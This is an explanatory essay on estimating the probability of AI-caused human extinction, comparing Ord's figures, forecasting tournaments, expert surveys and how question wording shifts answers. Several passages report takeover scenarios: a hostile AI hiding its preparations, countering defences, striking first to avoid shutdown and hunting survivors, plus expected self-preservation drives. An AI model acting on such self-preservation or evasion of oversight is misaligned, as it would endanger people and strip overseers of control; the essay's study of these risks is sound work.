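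Conditional probabilities give the right answer here, but they look surprisingly optimistic. The first thing has a 50% chance of going right. If it does, we are probably in a competent future, so the other three have chances of 82%, 89% and 90%, each conditional on the earlier ones going right. Multiplying the four gives a 33% chance of survival. Each thing has a 50% chance when considered separately, but multiplying those unconditional probabilities gives 6%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

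The same correlation raises the risk if doom is what requires four things to happen, as in the list of survival stories:

| | Four independent 50% chances | Four correlated 50% chances |
|---|---|---|
| Doom if all four must go right for survival | 94% | 67% |
| Doom if all four must go wrong for doom | 6% | 33% |

Ignoring this kind of correlation therefore tends to make the estimated risk too high for a list like Soares's and too low for a chain like Carlsmith's. Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises without their conditions, which doesn't affect whether the arguments for them work, but multiplying the probabilities of the restated premises would give the wrong overall probability.

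Growiec and Prettner's formula combines both forms, since doom requires a takeover and then at least one of two failures. Suppose p2, p3 and p4 are all 80% in a reckless world and all 20% in a careful one, and the two worlds are equally likely once TAI arrives. The risk given TAI is then 77% in the reckless world and 7% in the careful one, which averages to 42%. Using 50% for each step in the formula gives 37.5%, a fairly small error in this case.

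Safeguards can also undermine one another, as when successful oversight makes a ban on further research less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should put more effort into using accidents and near misses to win support for a ban.

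### Dividing up the total

An entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest instead starts with all the catastrophes AGI might cause and divides them up. It puts the chance of any such catastrophe at 26% if AGI arrives by 2070. It sorts possible futures by how intensely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether AI is aligned. For each type of future, it estimates how often people would lose control of the AI and how often humanity could recover.

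| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Existential catastrophe | Recoverable catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| People keep control of AI | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| All catastrophes from AGI | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

(Some rows and columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

This method makes it harder to exaggerate one danger without noticing, because the parts have to add up to 26%. But the result depends heavily on the 26%, which the authors derived from public forecasts on the website Metaculus and a separate model of when AGI will arrive. They said it was unclear how the forecasters had reached their numbers. If the total were 13% and were divided the same way, every figure in the table would be half as large.

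About half of the existential risk in their model comes from AI that people still control, for example when someone uses it to engineer a pandemic. Growiec and Prettner's tree gives most of these futures no risk. The 12% total includes futures in which civilisation ends permanently but some people survive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. The authors thought that losing 95% of the population, which would leave about 400 million people alive, could be enough to end civilisation permanently, because survivors would have no easily reached fossil fuels to rebuild with.

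## Why AI is usually the largest term in total existential risk

Growiec and Prettner's tree and Carlsmith's premises cover only dangers from AI. Humanity could also die out through a nuclear war or an engineered disease, whether or not anyone builds transformative AI. The total probability of doom from any cause is

P(doom) = P(TAI) × P(doom | TAI) + P(no TAI) × P(doom | no TAI)

When Growiec and Prettner call AI the prime contributor to p(doom), they imply that the first product is larger than the second. This can be false even if p(doom|TAI) is very high. Suppose someone thinks TAI would be 50% likely to kill everyone but has only a 2% chance of arriving, and puts the risk without it at 3%. Futures with TAI then contribute 1 percentage point to the total, and futures without it contribute almost 3. The first product is larger only if

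P(TAI) / P(no TAI) > P(doom | no TAI) / P(doom | TAI)

If the risk is 20% with TAI and 5% without it, more than half of the total risk lies in futures with TAI as long as the odds of TAI arriving are greater than 5/20, or one quarter. This is equivalent to a probability of arrival above 20%.

"Prime contributor" could also mean either the largest single cause or the cause of more than half the total risk. If AI accounts for 35% of the total risk, pandemics for 25%, nuclear war for 20% and everything else for 20%, AI is the largest single cause, but 65% of the risk comes from elsewhere. Nearly all published estimates rank AI as the largest single cause of extinction, but they differ on whether it accounts for more than half of the total.

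### AI's share of extinction and existential risk

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has the best-known breakdown of total existential risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the following century at 1 in 10. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 for a group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total was 1 in 6, so AI accounts for 60% of it.

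Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the others were right, AI would tie with engineered pandemics and its share of the total risk would fall to one third.

Growiec and Prettner report these figures as probabilities of extinction by 2100, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) also describes the 1 in 10 as a chance of extinction. But Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and this probably increases AI's share of the total. An AI could take permanent control and leave people alive, which would count as an existential catastrophe, whereas it is harder to see how an asteroid could permanently ruin the future without killing nearly everyone.

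AI did not always have such a lead. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a 2008 survey in which experts on global catastrophes put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. The experts put the risk from superintelligent AI at 5%, about a quarter of the total, and attributed most of the rest to other new technologies.

Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, Metaculus forecasters put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. "Near-extinction" may be a broad term here, since an earlier Metaculus series, described in Tamay (2021), *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, used it for a fall in population of at least 95% within 25 years. Growiec and Prettner also repeat a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody will lose points for wrongly predicting survival. This bias should lower the forecasts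 for every cause of extinction, so it casts more doubt on the 5% total than on AI's share of it.

The most careful comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts spent months forecasting and debating in teams. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers and for giving good written reasons. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. According to Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

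| Source | Outcome | From AI | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | 5% | About 60% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 6% | 50% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |

The estimates of total risk differ by a factor of 17, but AI's share of the total only ranges from 38% to 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for disease and nuclear war. Some people seem to be more worried in general, which raises both their AI estimate and their total, so part of the difference between people cancels out when one is divided by the other.

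The tournament shares are rough. The experts' 3% is the median of 29 AI specialists, while the 6% appears to be the median of experts from all the tournament's fields. The superforecasters' 1% total came from a separate question, and their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.47%. The rest might come from dangers the tournament didn't cover, or people might have rounded the total up to 1%. AI accounts for about 80% of the 0.47%.

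The superforecasters' answers also show how the first product shrinks when arrival is unlikely. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, but only a 13% chance of AGI arriving by then. The product is 0.13 percentage points, about an eighth of their total. This is approximate because medians don't multiply exactly, and it leaves out the chance that AI kills everyone if AGI arrives after 2070 or never arrives. Still, their ranking of AI as the largest cause doesn't imply that most of their p(doom) depends on AGI arriving by 2070.

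### AI's share of global catastrophes

Two sets of forecasts from 2026 are more recent, but they cover global catastrophes rather than extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe in which all the deaths fall within five years, both from any cause and from AI directly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

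The panel answered for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The rapid scenario is close to transformative AI as Growiec and Prettner define it, although AI in that scenario can't necessarily do every job.

| Median expert forecast of a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
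|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also divided each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk. AI's median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

The slow scenario only describes AI in 2030, so TAI could still arrive and cause a catastrophe in the following 70 years. The risk in that scenario is therefore not the risk if TAI never arrives, and the difference in risk between a world with TAI and one that never gets it might be larger than the difference between 10% and 2%.

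Participants in both camps agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some still doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models the same kind of question. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. This is repeated weekly so that the forecasts keep up with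 events. AIRO publishes the median of the four forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first forecasts, from 10 September, and the LEAP experts' forecasts made without any assumption about the speed of progress. The table also includes the forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

| Forecasters | Deadline | From AI | Any cause | AI's share |
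|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO models | Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| AIRO models | 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| AIRO models | 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| AIRO models | 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |
| LEAP experts | 2050 | 2% | 4.2% | 48% |
| LEAP experts | 2100 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Tournament experts | 2100 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |

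AIRO's share for AI is low at first, presumably because the models assign a low probability to sufficiently dangerous AI existing so soon. Nuclear war can kill a tenth of humanity with weapons that already exist.

The models' estimates of the risk from AI by 2050 are about three times as high as the LEAP experts'. The institute argues that these estimates deserve attention because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. However, a test can only score forecasts whose outcomes are known, and the four models' estimates range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

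Other models give similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one question about extinction or permanent disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers, and almost all the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had worked on the question separately, because the models were all trained on much the same human writing, including the published estimates of people like Ord.

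The shares in the table and those for other causes don't have to add up to 100%. One reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count. Extinction can happen only once, but several causes might contribute to it.

### Why natural disasters contribute so little

There is good evidence that AI poses a greater extinction risk than natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how large the natural risk could be, given how long humans have survived. With a constant yearly hazard μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly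 lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so the risk is probably lower than that too. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI by 2100 is more than 30 times the lowest limit.

Only a species that has survived can calculate these limits, so they may be too low because we were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long humans might take to become capable of science. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for luck at most roughly doubles the limits. This is because if the risk were high, nearly all species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so early, whereas humans took a long time. The argument fails if science necessarily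 takes almost 200,000 years to develop, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this, since biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins relay risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate ignores how natural disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Stone Age people didn't depend on power grids or food from other continents. But they also had no vaccines, grain stores or way to see an asteroid coming, so it isn't obvious whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

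We can't use our long survival to set similar limits on the risk from new technologies. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. By the standard that gives a yearly limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural disasters, this rules out only a yearly extinction risk from nuclear weapons above about 2.8%. Transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so we have no survival record that could rule out a high risk from it, though the lack of a record isn't evidence that the risk is high.

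### Why most other disasters leave survivors

People who rank AI above nuclear war or engineered disease mostly argue that other disasters, even terrible ones, would leave survivors. A limit on natural risk doesn't explain that ranking.

In the most pessimistic study that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people and leave about three billion alive. Most would die because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other climate modellers expect less smoke and milder effects. Natural pandemics also fall far short of extinction. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, and the diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed perhaps 90% of the people there. To wipe out humanity, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated groups, and kill or sterilise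 almost everyone it reached.

Engineered organisms are harder to dismiss. Researchers could in principle make "mirror bacteria", whose molecules are mirror images of those in known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on them because they might evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Experts disagree widely about the size of such risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, while Ord gave 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe.

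The superforecasters' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament fit this argument. Dividing their probability of extinction from each cause by their probability of a catastrophe from the same cause gives a rough idea of how often they think such a catastrophe would finish us off:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
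| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AIRO and LEAP forecasts therefore probably understate AI's share of extinction risk. If AI accounts for half the risk of catastrophe, and an AI catastrophe is ten times as likely as any other to kill everyone, then AI accounts for about 90% of extinction risk.

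An AI catastrophe might leave fewer survivors than other disasters, partly because an AI could adapt to what people do. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a model with three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a disaster, responding to it, and being resilient enough to survive it. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI could work against all three by hiding its preparations, countering the response and then looking for the people in shelters. Several tournament teams made similar arguments, noting that an AI might strike first to avoid being shut down and might need to succeed only once.

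Other participants thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult even for an adversary. Millions of people live in very remote places, and killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. It might also prefer to look for resources in space. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI would hunt down every survivor, but they matter less if people die because an AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, as in Greenblatt's main scenario.

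### What counts as caused by AI

The total-risk formula divides futures by whether TAI arrives, not by what kills people. If TAI arrives in 2035 and an asteroid kills everyone in 2090, the extinction counts towards P(doom | TAI), even if AI had nothing to do with it. For anyone who thinks TAI is nearly certain to arrive soon, the first product therefore contains nearly all of the risk, whatever its cause.

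Suppose TAI has a 90% chance of arriving. If it does, there is a 3% chance that AI causes extinction and a 4% chance that something else does. Without it, there is a 4% chance of extinction. The first product is 6.3 percentage points and the second is 0.4, so 94% of the risk lies in futures with TAI. But AI causes only 2.7 of the 6.7 points, or 40%. A claim about AI as a cause therefore needs a narrower formula:

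P(doom caused by TAI) = P(TAI) × P(doom caused by TAI | TAI)

The 2022 tournament's follow-up survey shows how easy it is to confuse extinction from AI with extinction from any cause. Hadshar's table lists the superforecasters' 1% as the risk of extinction from AI if AGI arrives by 2070, more than four times the 0.225% that the same people gave without that assumption. But the question as she quotes it asked for "the probability of human extinction", without mentioning a cause. Taken literally, the answers, 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts, should be compared with the tournament's forecasts for extinction from any cause, which were also 1% and 6%. On that reading, assuming AGI made no visible difference to the total. Participants had just spent months on questions about AI, so many may have assumed that the survey meant extinction from AI, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

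Even when the question about causes is clear, many disasters could fit under more than one heading. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord worries that language models could make it easier for terrorists to design and release a new pathogen. Few people want to do this, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will. If such an attack killed everyone, it would be both an engineered pandemic and an AI disaster. A nuclear war that began because military AI misread a warning would also fit under two headings.

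Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10%, made up of 4 percentage points from AI acting alone, 3 from pandemics that don't involve AI, and 3 from pandemics that terrorists could cause only with AI. AI's share of the total is 40% if the last group counts only as pandemic risk, and 70% if it counts only as AI risk. If it counts as both, AI's share is 70% and the pandemic share is 60%, which add up to 130%.

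AIRO counts a catastrophe as AI-related only if AI is its "proximate cause", and LEAP asks about catastrophes directly caused by AI. Both probably exclude some attacks in which AI only helped, although forecasters may have interpreted the criteria differently. Growiec and Prettner also exclude misuse. Ord has separate figures for unaligned AI and engineered pandemics, so a terrorist's AI-designed disease would presumably count under pandemics. If half of his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics depended on help from AI, counting that half as AI risk would raise AI's share of his total from 60% to 70%.

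The LEAP participants also disagreed about how much of the total risk to attribute to AI. Those who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave a low share thought war, disease and other dangers were substantial on their own. Some of this disagreement is therefore about how to classify risks, since two people could expect the same pandemic, with the same contribution from a chatbot, and attribute it to different causes.

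Someone deciding what to do would find it more useful to ask how much risk a particular measure would remove. Better safeguards on AI models and better screening of synthetic DNA orders might each prevent the same attack. Either could then deserve full credit if it were the only measure in place, and it wouldn't matter much which category of risk the attack was counted under.

### Whether AI could reduce the other risks

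AI might also prevent disasters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records this view from five speakers. They argue that humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that superintelligent AI could solve problems we currently can't, so it is more likely to save us from self-destruction than to destroy us.

AI could be the largest source of extinction risk and still lower the total. Suppose the chance of extinction is 7% without TAI, and that TAI would add a 3% risk from AI but cut the other risks to 2%. The total would fall to 5%, even though AI would account for 60% of it. A large share for AI therefore does not by itself show that building TAI is a mistake.

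On Ord's figures, TAI would add more existential risk over a century than it removed, even if it ended every other danger. He put the risk from AI at 20% if we create something more intelligent than ourselves, and the other risks total about 7%. At 7% a century, those other risks would add up to 20% after about three centuries. If the danger from AI comes only once, around its arrival, a TAI that permanently ended the others would by then have removed as much risk as it added, provided nothing else could have reduced them in the meantime. Waiting until TAI is safer might give the same protection with less risk.

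The LEAP forecasts give little sign that experts expect such protection this century. With rapid progress, the forecasts are 15% for total risk and 10% for AI, which leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the forecast for AI is 2%, or 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5%. This calculation is crude because it mixes medians from different people, and some catastrophes might overlap. But if experts expected powerful AI to prevent many wars and pandemics, the risk from everything else should be clearly lower in the rapid scenario.

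### Forecasters who put other causes first

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are the main exception to AI ranking first, at least for catastrophes. They put a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. At the end of the tournament, the organisers asked them how they would divide $50 billion between the risks if nobody were yet spending anything on them. They gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. But they put AI first when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. They evidently thought AI was a smaller problem than nuclear war but a more neglected one.

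In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he had become more worried about nuclear war because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He had kept his earlier estimate low partly because nobody knew how existing arsenals could cause extinction. He now expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, which would weaken that argument. He also thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of expected warming.

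On Ord's figures, the risk from nuclear war would have to rise 100-fold to match the risk from AI. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was only five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They disagreed with Ord even more about which risk ranks second. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, according to a calculation by a commenter on the tournament's announcement. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics.

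The experts' higher estimate for AI may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been less careful where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They could also have expected the danger to come late, in which case their short-range forecasts should look ordinary. Who took part can't fully explain why AI ranks first, because the superforecasters also ranked it first for extinction.

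Their low estimates for AI depended heavily on their doubts that AGI would arrive. Suppose the 1% they gave if AGI arrives refers to extinction from AI. Raising the chance of arrival from 13% to 80%, with no change in how dangerous they thought AGI would be, would then bring AI's contribution to at least 0.8%. Everything else contributes about 0.6%, so AI would account for more than half of their total risk.

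There is good reason to think that forecasters have been too slow to expect powerful AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. LEAP's experts made their catastrophe forecasts in May and June, before the proof appeared. If they now put more weight on rapid progress, their overall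 estimate of AI's share should move from about 50% towards the 67% they gave for that scenario.

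## What experts answer when asked, and how the question changes it

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Three years earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that only 35% of researchers would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress slowed down, while 38% preferred it to speed up. The two surveys used different questions, so the shift in opinion may be smaller than it looks. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, because one person might want a pause at a 1% risk and another might want to press on at 10%.

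Grace did ask for probabilities in her survey, which she has run four times since 2016 for AI Impacts, a research group. The latest full results are from the 2023 survey. In October 2025, she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In October 2023, Grace and her team emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

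Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of a particular cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
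| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

None of these figures is an estimate of p(doom|TAI), because the questions are not conditional on transformative AI arriving, and they also cover outcomes in which people survive without any power. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but sees some signs that the share is small, such as comments from several participants that they had other disasters in mind.

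A fourth question, which went to all participants, comes closer to p(doom|TAI). Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. This definition is almost the same as Growiec and Prettner's for transformative AI. Participants then divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of participants gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists put extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more.

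### How the wording moved the answers

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so answers to the second question in the table should have been no higher than answers to the first. Instead, the second question's median was twice as high, as it was in 2022 too. The means differ by 3.2 points, and with groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the general claim that includes it, probably because the story is easier to imagine.

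The answers to the fourth question are also hard to reconcile with the rest. The mean estimate was 9% when respondents had to assume that the most capable AI arrives and 14% to 19% when they didn't, although the same people answered both kinds of question. If the most capable AI is the most dangerous, that assumption should raise the estimate, or leave it unchanged for someone already certain of its arrival. Some respondents may not think that disempowerment is extremely bad. The format probably explains more of the difference, since someone who has to divide 100% between five outcomes has less left for each than someone filling in a single blank.

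The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among American college graduates. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. It gave another group some examples of low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

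AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a risk as small as one in a million, because someone who believed that would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Also, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines have presumably come across other small risks, and they gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought little about it. These are good reasons to think the researchers' answers wouldn't fall by a factor of 750,000 if the question were asked differently, but they don't rule out a fall by a factor of five.

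Wording also changed the forecasts of when AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues got a 50% chance by 2047 when they asked about machines that outperform people at every task, and by 2116 when they asked about machines that could take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The difference affects any conversion of the 100-year answer into a probability given arrival. Under the occupation forecast, full automation had only about an even chance of arriving within those 100 years, so the 5% would become nearly 10%. The task forecast would raise it less.

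### Who answered and who didn't

About 58% of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but 85% of the people Grace's team contacted didn't respond. The share of all the AI authors contacted who hold this view could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if every nonrespondent disagreed, to 94%, if every nonrespondent agreed. Narrowing that range would require evidence about the people who didn't respond.

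The AI Impacts invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50, so few people could have taken part because they were worried about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines, and the median risk was still 5% among people who had hardly thought about them. Some of the bias also lowers the estimate, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did gave a higher median risk of 10%.

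Alarmed volunteers are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% median. AI researchers' skill at forecasting is more doubtful. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, without human input. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in November 2026. A mathematician was involved, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, but 27 years now looks far too long. Researchers can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about its dangers, but those who expected decades to prepare may well have given a lower risk for that reason.

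### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Among researchers in the same survey who answered a question about other people's concern over future AI risks, 55% thought it was largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether AI experts instead know little about AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

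In this part of the survey, Field asked participants to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than give a number for p(doom). Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they gave more priority to safety research.

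| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professional groups differ greatly on whether we could turn off AIs that try to preserve themselves, but hardly at all on whether AIs will try. A survey limited to the motives of future AIs would therefore miss much of what separates safety researchers from their colleagues.

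Agreement with a statement is also a poor substitute for a probability. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could consistently do so if they thought that the risk was 2%, that most people put it at 20%, and that 2% was still worth worrying about.

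Field found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. All the participants were familiar with machine learning algorithms, but 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument depends. Field suggests that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining such concepts.

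That would help if unfamiliarity is what keeps people unconcerned. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn these terms as part of their job. Ten worried people who know all the vocabulary could account for much of the correlation in a sample of 111. The difference between 5% and 9% in Grace's much larger survey is ambiguous in the same way, and is also small compared with the disagreement among experts. If more thought does raise people's estimates, it apparently doesn't raise them far.

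### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 AI-risk sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

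The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people wouldn't count, so this definition is much closer to extinction than the one in Grace's survey.

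| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried, and the arguments may not have been the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

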